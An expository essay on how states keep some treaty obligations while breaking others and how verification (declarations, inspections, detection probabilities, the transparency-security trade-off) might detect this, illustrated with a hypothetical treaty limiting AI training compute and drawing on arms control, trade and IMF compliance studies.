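# Selective compliance with international treaties, and how verification could detect it in AI safety agreements

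## What selective compliance is, and what verification checks

Selective compliance with a treaty means keeping some of its obligations while neglecting or breaking others, in a pattern that follows the state's interests. Suppose two rival states sign a treaty on advanced AI. Each promises to declare its large data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train AI models, and to open them to visitors twice a year. Each also promises not to train any model with more than an agreed amount of computation. One state declares all its data centres on time and admits the visitors, but between visits it uses one of those centres to train a model far over the limit. Because it kept two of its three promises, this state would look mostly compliant on a simple count, even though it broke the one that led the other state to sign.

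Scholars have studied selective compliance for decades in treaties on arms, trade, pollution and human rights, and it would matter at least as much in an agreement on AI safety. Detecting it depends on verification, which means using information about what a party does to judge whether it is keeping its obligations.

### Compliance and effect

The usual legal definition of a treaty, from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, estimated that about 3,000 treaties among several states and 27,000 between two were in effect. An obligation is anything a treaty requires a party to do or not do. Obligations vary in strictness even within one treaty, where "must" marks a hard rule and "should" a soft one. A treaty binds only the states that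 consent to it, usually by ratification, a formal act that requires a legislative vote in most countries. Under the Vienna Convention, a party must then carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

Compliance is the match between a state's conduct and the rule. Implementation is putting a commitment into practice by passing laws, setting up agencies and enforcing the rules at home. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) uses "effectiveness" to mean the degree to which a rule brings about a desired change in behaviour. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer, 2014) treats it as a comparison between what a state does with the law in place and what it would have done without it. In the AI example, a national law against oversized training runs would be implementation, and staying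 under the limit would be compliance. The treaty would be effective only if the state trained smaller models than it otherwise would have.

A state can therefore comply without changing anything it does. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, measured cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from a 1990 baseline. Meyer points out that Russia's emissions had already dropped steeply by the time it ratified, because the Soviet economy had collapsed in the meantime. Raustiala describes the same coincidence for many environmental treaties in the former Soviet states, where discharges fell with economic output and compliance was perfect although the treaties had done nothing. Sometimes negotiators choose requirements that match what states already do or want to do. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas close to what the industry wanted to catch. In the talks on acid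 rain, the United States pressed for a standard of "best available technology", having already installed much of that technology. Because states write the rules that bind them, any government can easily earn a good compliance record by promising little. Such treaties lack depth, which is the extent to which a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty.

A rule can also change behavior even when people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. Los Angeles could exceed the American ozone limit on 180 days a year in the late 1980s, and the official estimate for 1999 was under sixty. The city was still in breach, but its air was much cleaner. Raustiala acknowledges that the law may not account for all of the improvement.

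Results like these led some political scientists to give up compliance as a measure. In *Resurrecting Compliance*, Putnam (2019) calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. Verification gives a more practical reason to keep the measure, since inspectors can check whether a state complied but not why. They could confirm that Russia's emissions were below its Kyoto target, but not that the treaty was the reason. Because verification checks only compliance, the parties to a shallow treaty can pass every inspection even if the treaty achieves nothing.

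### The forms of selective compliance

Compliance is seldom a simple yes or no. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, observed that states often act in deliberately ambiguous, slow or confusing ways, often where others can hardly check. Selective compliance of this kind takes several forms, which leave different traces.

The simplest form of selective compliance is to meet the easy obligations and neglect the hard ones. A government might file its annual reports, for example, but not scrap its weapons or close its factories. It need not hide this, and outsiders may see only a series of missed deadlines. Selective compliance of this kind distorts any score that counts all obligations equally. There is no obvious better score because, as Simmons notes, it is far from clear what belongs in the denominator of a compliance rate.

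It is worse for security when a party makes an honest declaration but also runs an undeclared programme. A declaration is a party's formal statement of the sites, items or activities that a treaty covers. It is correct if everything in it is true, but it is complete only if the party has no undeclared sites, which are facilities that the treaty covers but the party has not reported. Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct by visiting the listed sites. Even many visits that find no violations are weak evidence that it is complete, because undeclared sites could be anywhere else. Some members of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) wanted verification to confirm both correctness and completeness, while others thought that this would depend on the scope of each agreement.

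A state may also keep its weapons or AI training runs within a treaty's limits but refuse inspections, perhaps to protect military or commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from a state that refuses inspections to hide a violation. The United Nations (2007) panel of government experts on verification warned that partial or reluctant cooperation may arouse suspicion. A partial remedy is managed access, which is inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

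A state can also stay just inside the wording of a treaty. A training run that stops one per cent short of the limit complies with the letter of the treaty, even if the finished model can do exactly what the other side feared. The most literal reading may be wrong, however, because the United Nations convention requires parties to interpret a treaty in good faith and in the light of its object and purpose. But most international rules are vague enough for governments to keep arguing about their meaning long after signing, and Meyer sees many compliance disputes as a continuation of the original negotiation. Whether such a training run counts as a breach may therefore depend on which side's interpretation prevails.

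The state in the opening example complied only while others were watching. The monitoring data are accurate but misleading, because they describe only the times and places that the monitors covered. Similarly, a government that chooses which obligation to break will tend to choose one where it expects others to see least, so a good record on the well-watched parts of a treaty is poor evidence of compliance with the rest.

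### Reservations, incapacity and withdrawal

Some conduct that resembles selective compliance is lawful or innocent. When a state joins a treaty, it can openly make a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are also reciprocal under the convention, so a state that exempts itself from a clause frees its partners from the same clause in their dealings with it. Other choices are written into the treaty itself. *Clauses Providing Possibility of Choice in International Treaties* (Takó, 2023) describes clauses that let states adapt an agreement's content to their national needs and interests. Arms control treaties generally allow no reservations,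 so a government that dislikes one clause has to accept it, stay out of the treaty, or cheat.

Other states fail to comply because they cannot do better. According to the United Nations panel, some have serious trouble controlling what private persons and organisations do on their territory, and some misunderstand what they signed. One school of international lawyers thinks that most non-compliance is not deliberate. The panel recommends advice and practical help for inadvertent breaches, and stronger measures for deliberate ones that threaten other parties. Telling the two apart is hard, since a missed deadline looks the same in both cases. The pattern of failures helps somewhat, because an overstretched ministry should miss easy duties as well as demanding ones, and should improve once it gets help. Incapacity is a limited legal excuse. A party may plead impossibility as a ground for leaving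 a treaty only if an object that performance requires has permanently disappeared or been destroyed, and a shortage of money or staff does not meet that test.

Withdrawal, finally, is done openly. A state may leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal but implies a right to it, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under the United Nations convention, a state may withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the treaty or the other parties allow otherwise. A government therefore usually has no lawful way to drop a single clause. Selective compliance lets it stop following that clause without notice or the other parties' consent, while still benefiting from what they do under the treaty.

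### How verification works

Monitoring is collecting information on what a party does, and verification is using that information to judge whether the party is complying. This definition is largely undisputed. In 2023, a United Nations group of experts from 25 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed by consensus on a similar working definition of verification for nuclear disarmament. Most of the difficulty is in collecting the information and reaching a judgement from it.

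Verification usually begins with a declaration, in which each party reports what it has and so gives the others a baseline to check. The parties then monitor each other, partly through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, used without entering the other party's territory. Monitoring may also rely on instruments that the host has accepted, such as cameras in a sensitive facility.

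Routine inspections send people to declared sites. Challenge inspections send them at short notice to sites that another party suspects, which makes them the obvious way to look for an undeclared programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, provides for short-notice inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal. But a challenge inspection works only if a party is willing to request it and knows where to send the inspectors, and if the inspectors arrive before all signs of the violation are gone and get enough access to find them. The United Nations panel added that under some agreements states regard challenge inspections as so sensitive that they hardly ever use them.

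An international agency may carry out the inspections, but according to the panel, the states that are parties to the treaty have final responsibility for judging compliance. Good evidence does not always settle the question, because inspectors may see equipment plainly and still be unable to confirm a violation if it has both civilian and military uses.

The last step is the response, and deterrence depends on it, because a government that expects no consequences has little reason to fear detection. The strongest remedy in the United Nations convention is available only for a material breach, which is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits such a breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. Breaking a minor clause gives the other party no such right, so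 a careful violator has some reason to start with minor clauses. The injured party can also lose the right to invoke a breach if it learns of the breach and accepts, by its conduct, that the treaty continues as before.

The judgement may miss a violation that has occurred, or it may raise a false alarm by finding a violation where a party has complied. Detection probability is the chance that verification finds a violation that has occurred. Suppose a satellite shows one of the declared data centres drawing unusual amounts of power. The cause might be the forbidden training run or a busy month for ordinary customers. If the other government treats every such reading as a breach, it will catch more violations but accuse more innocent parties than if it waits for proof beyond doubt, in which case it will accuse almost no innocent parties but miss many violations. With the same evidence, it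 can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, and this trade-off can be calculated. Better evidence, from closer access or more sensors, can reduce both.

The two errors also have different consequences. A missed violation leaves the honest party as the only one restraining itself. A false alarm can wreck a treaty that everyone was keeping, and after several false alarms governments may stop believing true ones. The United Nations panel wanted parties to be able to detect a violation before it threatens the core security aims of the agreement, and a finding after that point is not much more useful than a missed violation.

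### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models, usually from game theory, show what follows from assumptions about what governments stand to gain or lose, but not whether real governments fit those assumptions. Statistical studies compare many states, but states choose which treaties to join, so good behaviour among members may reflect the kind of state that joins. Simmons warned in her 2010 review that almost all such studies have this problem and that the corrections for it are highly imperfect. Case histories show in detail how a state cheated and how others found out, but they necessarily leave out cheating that nobody found. Natural experiments, in which one condition changes while much else stays the same, are better evidence of cause. Raustiala gives the example of Montana, which tried a rule of reasonable speed in place of a daytime limit. The share of motorists driving above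 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months, though most of those drivers came from other states. A treaty allows a similar comparison if its monitoring changes while it is in force. Tests and inspection records provide detection rates that are valid for the conditions in which they were measured. For limits on AI training, there is no treaty record to study, only engineering estimates, laboratory experiments and proposals for institutions. These can show that a detection method might work, but not how a government would behave once it was in place.

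## Why a state keeps one obligation and breaks another

Scholars disagree about whether states usually break treaty obligations on purpose. The management school attributes most breaches to confusion, weak administration and delay, and recommends helping states comply. If it is right, states should fail mainly at obligations that are hard to understand or carry out. The enforcement school thinks that governments weigh what they would gain from a violation against what they would lose, so demanding obligations need penalties behind them. On this view, states should fail where they would benefit from cheating and others are unlikely to notice or respond.

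### Help or penalties

Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known case for managing breaches in *On Compliance*. They conceded that no count of breaches could establish how well states comply with treaties in general. They regarded "states generally comply" and "states cheat whenever it suits them" as rival assumptions, not findings, and thought the first more useful. A breach, they argued, very often involves no decision to cheat. It may result from ambiguous wording, incapacity, or social and economic changes that take longer than the negotiators allowed. They thought overall compliance need only reach a level that the parties find acceptable, given the interests that the treaty protects.

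They also cited the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign policy for inconvenient commitments that the government had seriously considered breaking. He found only forty cases of theoretical interest. The number may be low because governments rarely want to break their promises, or because they make few that they will later want to break.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued for the second reading. They agreed that states generally comply and are rarely punished, but did not accept that this makes penalties unnecessary. They gave the example of a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. It may not need the rehearsals, or it may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they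 expect everybody to violate, so good compliance may only reflect shallow treaties that demand little change. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both sides had planned.

Downs and colleagues have more difficulty explaining the treaties from the end of the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the first START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, both without enforcement provisions. They reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons no longer existed. That is plausible for START but less so for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, when that system was still in place.

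Trade better fits the argument that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. In the 1990s, governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers and also created the World Trade Organization, where a winning state may retaliate unless every member objects.

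Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported a more systematic test he had run with two colleagues. They read fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, a fine or enforcement through national law. The team then scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, which they estimated from how far members' behaviour had changed since signing. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

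The depth score, which Downs calls "admittedly crude", measures all the change that followed an agreement, including some that would have happened anyway, like the fall in Russian emissions before Kyoto. If penalties make states change their behaviour, they also raise a treaty's depth score. The correlation would then be evidence that enforcement works, but not that governments add penalties because a treaty is deep. The sample is also small, with only ten agreements that name sanctions, and it covers a single field. A cleaner test would compare equally deep treaties with and without enforcement, but Downs points out that states make too few deep treaties without it.

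Downs also doubted that ambiguity and incapacity are as innocent as they look. Negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree on it, and a government can later use the vagueness to excuse a deliberate breach. Capacity is partly a choice, since governments decide how much money and attention to give a treaty. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, for example, rich states that could have afforded to monitor their fishermen saw little reason to do so while other fleets ignored the rules. Aid can even encourage breaches if other governments notice that non-compliance brings money. But Downs and colleagues offered these cases as counterexamples, not as typical breaches, and neither school has shown what share of breaches is deliberate.

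### When a violation pays

A short calculation summarizes the enforcement school's reasoning. Let G be a state's gain from an undetected violation, and let p be the probability of detection. If others detect the violation, the state loses the gain and suffers a penalty S. On average, violating is then worth (1 − p)G − pS and complying is worth zero, so deterrence requires p to be greater than G/(G + S).

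In the imaginary AI treaty, the other side would almost certainly notice if the state refused visits to a declared data centre, but it would probably miss an oversized training run between visits. Suppose the detection probability, p, is 0.9 for the first obligation and 0.1 for the second, and that breaking either has a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30. The detection probability needed to deter a breach is then 10/40, or 0.25. Breaking the first obligation is worth 1 − 27 = −26, so the state keeps it. Breaking the second is worth 9 − 3 = +6, so the state breaks it, even though the gain and penalty are the same. If the penalty falls from 30 to 2, the detection probability needed rises to 0.83.

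A state usually gains more by breaking a deep, or demanding, obligation than a shallow one, so deterring a violation requires a higher chance of detection. With a penalty of 30, a shallow obligation that is worth 1 to break needs a detection probability of only 0.03, while a deep one worth 90 needs 0.75. Downs and colleagues found a similar relation for two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a number of periods. Sustaining a tariff cut of 5 per cent requires a threat of two such periods, and deeper cuts require longer ones. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, even the threat of abandoning the agreement forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The penalty has to match the violator's gain, so a fine that fully compensates the victim may be too small if the violator gained more than the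 victim lost.

Other parties may punish a violation by dropping the same obligation, withholding a loan, or shutting the violator out of another agreement. The violator may also lose its reputation for keeping promises, which makes other states less willing to make later treaties with it. Downs counts all of these penalties as enforcement, whether or not the treaty mentions them, and thinks much of the disagreement with international lawyers arises because they look mainly at formal clauses. But other states can punish or distrust a violator only if they learn of the violation, so these penalties don't protect an obligation that nobody monitors.

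Retaliation is also weak in some fields. Nobody can exclude a polluter from cleaner air, and polluting more in return would harm states that complied. In a large treaty, each member has less reason to take on the burden of punishing violators. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist whom both schools cite, adds that a single violation may not be worth a response. The penalty for breaking a minor clause may therefore be close to zero, even if members would defend the treaty as a whole.

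Governments sometimes keep penalties low on purpose, which is how Downs explains GATT's weak enforcement. Politicians wanted free trade most of the time, but they expected domestic industries to press them hard to break the rules in a severe recession. So they accepted penalties that were high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. Suppose p is 0.5 and the penalty is 30. If breaking a rule is worth 10 in a normal year and 50 in a recession, the expected payoff from breaking it rises from −10 to +10. The state would then keep the rule in normal years and break it in a recession, even if monitoring stayed the same.

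Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a violator loses its gain when others detect the violation. That is true of a weapon it must scrap, but perhaps not of knowledge it has acquired. If the violator keeps the gain, p must exceed G/S. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the required probability of detection rises from 0.25 to 0.33. With a penalty of 2, even certain detection would not deter the violation.

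The simple model also omits what a state spends on cheating, which matters to the dispute between the schools. Chayes and Chayes thought that a high chance of discovery could deter a violator even without sanctions, because it lowers the expected benefit. Downs and colleagues called it naive to rely on transparency alone when the benefits of cheating are great. They are right in the simple model, where a state that faces no penalty gains from cheating unless detection is certain. But if a state must spend 3 on a violation worth 10, and discovery removes that value, a detection probability above 0.7 is enough to deter it without a penalty. Transparency alone may therefore suffice for violations that are expensive and lose their value on discovery.

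A longer violation is more likely to be detected. If the chance of detection is 0.1 in each year and the years are independent, it grows to about 0.27 over three years, just above the threshold of 0.25. A three-year violation would then not be worthwhile, although a one-year violation would. False alarms weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability 0.1, the required detection probability rises from 0.25 to 0.325. Downs recommends requiring more evidence before punishing and making the penalty heavier, but he notes that leaders who wait for more evidence can be accused of ignoring violations.

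The penalty isn't fixed either, because somebody has to impose it and usually loses something by doing so. In a model of environmental agreements, McEvoy finds that costly enforcement makes cooperation worthwhile in fewer circumstances, though the agreements that form attract more members. Penalties may also weaken other motives for compliance. Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites some evidence from private contracts that outside coercion can crowd out the parties' own efforts to keep an agreement going. Compliance also depends on many people within a state. A minister may sincerely intend to comply while the officials responsible find it easier to do a poor job, so the breach is deliberate at one level of government and accidental at another.

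### The transparency-security trade-off

In this calculation, closer monitoring only helps, yet governments that intend to comply often refuse it. Inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their own government in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this refusal explains why states seldom limit their weapons by treaty, although they spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016 and could save much of it by agreement. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

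In their formal model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt costs k and succeeds within the period with probability λ, and success becomes known at once. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. One period of cheating therefore ends the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, the state has no reason to cheat as long as

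(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × V ≥ λA − k.

Here V is the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and A is the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished. To illustrate with invented numbers, let V be 10, A be 50 and k be 1. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the watching state needs a τ of at least 0.33. If that probability rises to 0.15, it needs at least 0.59. States that can arm quickly therefore require closer monitoring.

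Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was arming, there would be no maximum, and in the model a deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. Where satellites and spies already provide enough information, states can do without inspections and avoid the trade-off.

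Coe and Vaynman tested these predictions on three periods of history. One was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when American intelligence could not establish from outside whether Saddam Hussein had given up his nuclear, biological and chemical programmes. He had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not examine one without learning about the other. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

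Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one without inspections. Factories for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription let armies expand fast. Only intrusive inspections could have verified limits on those forces. Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

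The naval treaties were less secure than this account suggests. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, and that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. The Admiralty had admitted that spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but had thought such excesses unimportant. Outsiders could apparently count ships much more reliably than they could estimate their tonnage, and some navies seem to have cheated where the measurement was poor, as the deterrence model would predict.

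Cold War talks on freezing the number of nuclear delivery systems failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to improvements in satellites. The missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) talks were smaller and mobile, so satellites were not enough to verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The eventual treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

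The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is evidently not rare. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and they judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials believed or said at the time. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can cite secrecy instead. During the INF talks, Soviet leaders concluded that their own military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so they changed their opinion of the secrets inspectors might see, although the secrets themselves had changed little.

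The trade-off may also explain why detection probabilities can differ so much within one treaty. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, which a nuclear weapon needs. Inspectors at those bases might have identified targets for a future attack. If negotiators generally arrange the closest monitoring at sites with few other secrets, a state that wants to cheat will find the weakest monitoring at its most secretive sites. Coe and Vaynman respond to critics of the deal that perfect transparency may have been unobtainable, and that imperfect transparency may still deter cheating.

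Several things could ease the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. A neutral agency could inspect and report only whether a state complied, but both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and keep out spies. Better sensors could reduce the need for inspections. Open societies should also find agreements with each other easier, because outsiders already know much about them.

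### Military technology with civilian uses

The technology itself affects how much inspectors must see and what else they will learn. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two properties often lumped together as "dual use". The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on physical features such as size, whether the two versions are developed differently, how the owner deploys them, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. A warship looks unlike a cargo ship, while many military drones look the same as civilian ones. If distinguishability is low, a state can pass off banned military activity as civilian, so monitors need closer access.

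Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Long-range rockets have low integration because they have few uses besides nuclear strikes and space launches. Ships have high integration, so an inspector who visits a shipyard to verify a limit on battleships may learn about many other vessels. Integration therefore mainly affects the security requirement, while distinguishability mainly affects the transparency requirement.

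Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies by these properties and examined attempts to limit each one. Their results fall into four groups:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles, as with long-range ballistic missiles | States avoid intrusive inspections but need them less, as with aircraft and warships |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | States need intensive inspections but can often accept them, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with drones, cyber weapons and space weapons |

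"Dual Use Deception" uses the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are widely integrated into the economy or the military. Monitors need close access to these technologies, and the inspected state has the most to lose from granting it. Nuclear technology shows that states can still reach an agreement when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Civilian and military nuclear programmes overlap a great deal, but inspectors at an enrichment plant learn fairly little about the rest of the economy.

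The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because it rests on 24 cases and two properties that take judgement to assess. Commercial interests could also explain the dead zone. Governments may refuse to limit a technology that the whole economy uses because it is valuable, even if monitoring would reveal no secrets. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states do not want to give up civilian benefits, and they claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, all else being equal.

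Neither property explains timing, since states may refuse inspections for decades and then accept them for the same kind of weapon. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, looks to domestic politics for the cause, arguing that social unrest or a change of leader makes a rival's future conduct uncertain, which can make an agreement possible. The kind of agreement depends on what the states previously expected of each other. States that had relied on informal understandings protect themselves with a lightly monitored treaty, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on cooperation but insist on intensive verification. Her evidence consists of data on many agreements and case histories that include the superpowers, India and Pakistan.

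The INF Treaty seems to fit the second path, in which governments accept intrusive monitoring when they distrust a rival but have some new reason to think it may have changed. The United States had long expected the Soviet Union to cheat, and the successful round of talks began in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. If Vaynman is right, a change in a rival's leadership may lead a government to accept a verification method it rejects today, even if the method and the secrets at risk stay the same.

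## Which factors predict compliance: statistical studies

The enforcement school predicts that compliance falls as obligations become more burdensome and rises with monitoring and penalties, while the management school predicts that it depends more on money and trained officials. Researchers have tested both predictions with data on many states and treaties. Most of these studies compare states or treaties with one another, so their results show more about who complies overall than about which obligations a particular state will drop.

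### What 224 studies found when combined

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the widest survey. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team went through 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines separate studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

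The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction, and some were associated with worse outcomes.

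The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier describes enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, defined it more loosely and included "naming and shaming". The finding therefore supports formal sanctions but not necessarily publicity. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses, perhaps because trading partners can retaliate whether or not a treaty mentions it.

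The title of Poirier and Hoffman's study, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, claims more than their evidence supports. They acknowledge that some of the treaties without a measured effect may lack rigorous studies. The 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the roughly 250,000 that exist, and they are not a random sample, since researchers choose treaties that have data.

The common scale also makes effects hard to compare because a Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. An effect of 1 has a Z of 4 if its standard error is 0.25, but a Z of only 1 if its standard error is 1. Trade economists can often use data on thousands of pairs of countries over many years, whereas studies of an arms treaty may have only a few dozen cases. Some of the advantage of trade treaties could therefore come from having more data.

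The outcomes also measure the effects of treaties rather than compliance with them. Poirier and Hoffman report lower child labour and easier migration under GATT among the largest intended effects, but GATT contains no obligation on either, so these effects are weak evidence of whether states kept their promises.

Another meta-analysis supports the positive result for trade. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, by Campos, Larch and colleagues, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and GATT. The estimates varied widely in size and even in sign, but on average membership was associated with more trade. Campos and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. They suggest this may be because the first study found no significant effect and started a debate in which either answer was worth publishing.

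The effects in the Hoffman study were largest when measured from the signing of a treaty, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier suggest that negotiation and publicity influence governments more than the legal obligation does. But governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies, and the effect measured from signing would then include changes that the treaty did not cause.

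### Whether treaties constrain states or attract the willing

This problem is called selection bias, and the best-known dispute about it concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. For example, the authorities should make foreign currency available to an importer who has a foreign bill to pay. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF publishes data on its members' restrictions, so researchers can observe conduct even when nobody has made an accusation.

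Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that accepting the IMF's Article VIII rule against restricting payments changes what governments do because investors and traders monitor compliance. The IMF can deny its resources to a violator, but it has done so very sparingly, and members that vote for a punishment may worry about receiving the same treatment later. A government that breaks its promise may instead lose business to more predictable countries. After controlling for other influences, Simmons found that states that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments.

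She also found that governments complied more often when others in their region did and when they had a reputation for the rule of law at home. The regional pattern fits her theory, since investors cannot easily punish many violators at once and may assume that a widespread breach is excusable. The commitment had an especially strong effect in the first few years after a period of restrictions, when a government presumably most needed to regain trust.

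Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had signed Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 per cent (1,326 of 1,746) for states that had not signed. But the share of signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent in the roughly four years before they signed. Other things equal, states that would sign within four years behaved no differently from states that had already signed.

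The IMF helped produce this pattern by urging members to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards, so it admitted few governments that were likely to break the rule at once. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Any later difference in health may come from the drug or from whatever made some patients choose it.

A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that 50 governments favour open markets and restrict payments 20 per cent of the time, while 50 others distrust them and restrict payments 80 per cent of the time. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second sign, and signing changes nobody's behaviour, signatories will restrict payments 32 per cent of the time and the rest 68 per cent. The treaty appears to cut restrictions by 36 percentage points, although it had no effect.

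Researchers can correct for this if they can measure how much each government favours open markets. Von Stein's concern was with motives that nobody can measure, such as political will. In simplified form, her approach treats signing and restricting as two linked equations:

signing = a × (measured conditions) + u

restricting = b × (signed or not) + c × (measured conditions) + e

Here b is the effect of signing, while u and e stand for everything unmeasured. A high u makes a government keen to sign, and a low e makes it reluctant to restrict. If governments with a high u also tend to have a low e, an ordinary regression will wrongly include the effect of these unmeasured factors in its estimate of b. Von Stein estimated the link between u and e together with the model's other parameters. She concluded that the unmeasured motives for signing made compliance considerably more likely, and that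 the legal commitment seemed to have little constraining power.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that treaties can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not refute constraint. They also objected that von Stein's estimator makes strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed and is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it may not approach the true value even with unlimited data. They instead used matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that resemble them on measured conditions, and again found that the commitment had a significant effect. Matching makes the result less dependent on the form of the equations, but it cannot correct for unmeasured motives, the problem von Stein had originally raised.

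The fall in restrictions before signature is strong evidence of screening, because it is visible in the raw data. Estimates of any remaining constraint from the treaty depend much more on the choice of model. The treaty may also have caused part of the fall, if some governments removed restrictions to qualify for Article VIII status. Both a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories and a correction for selection would miss that effect.

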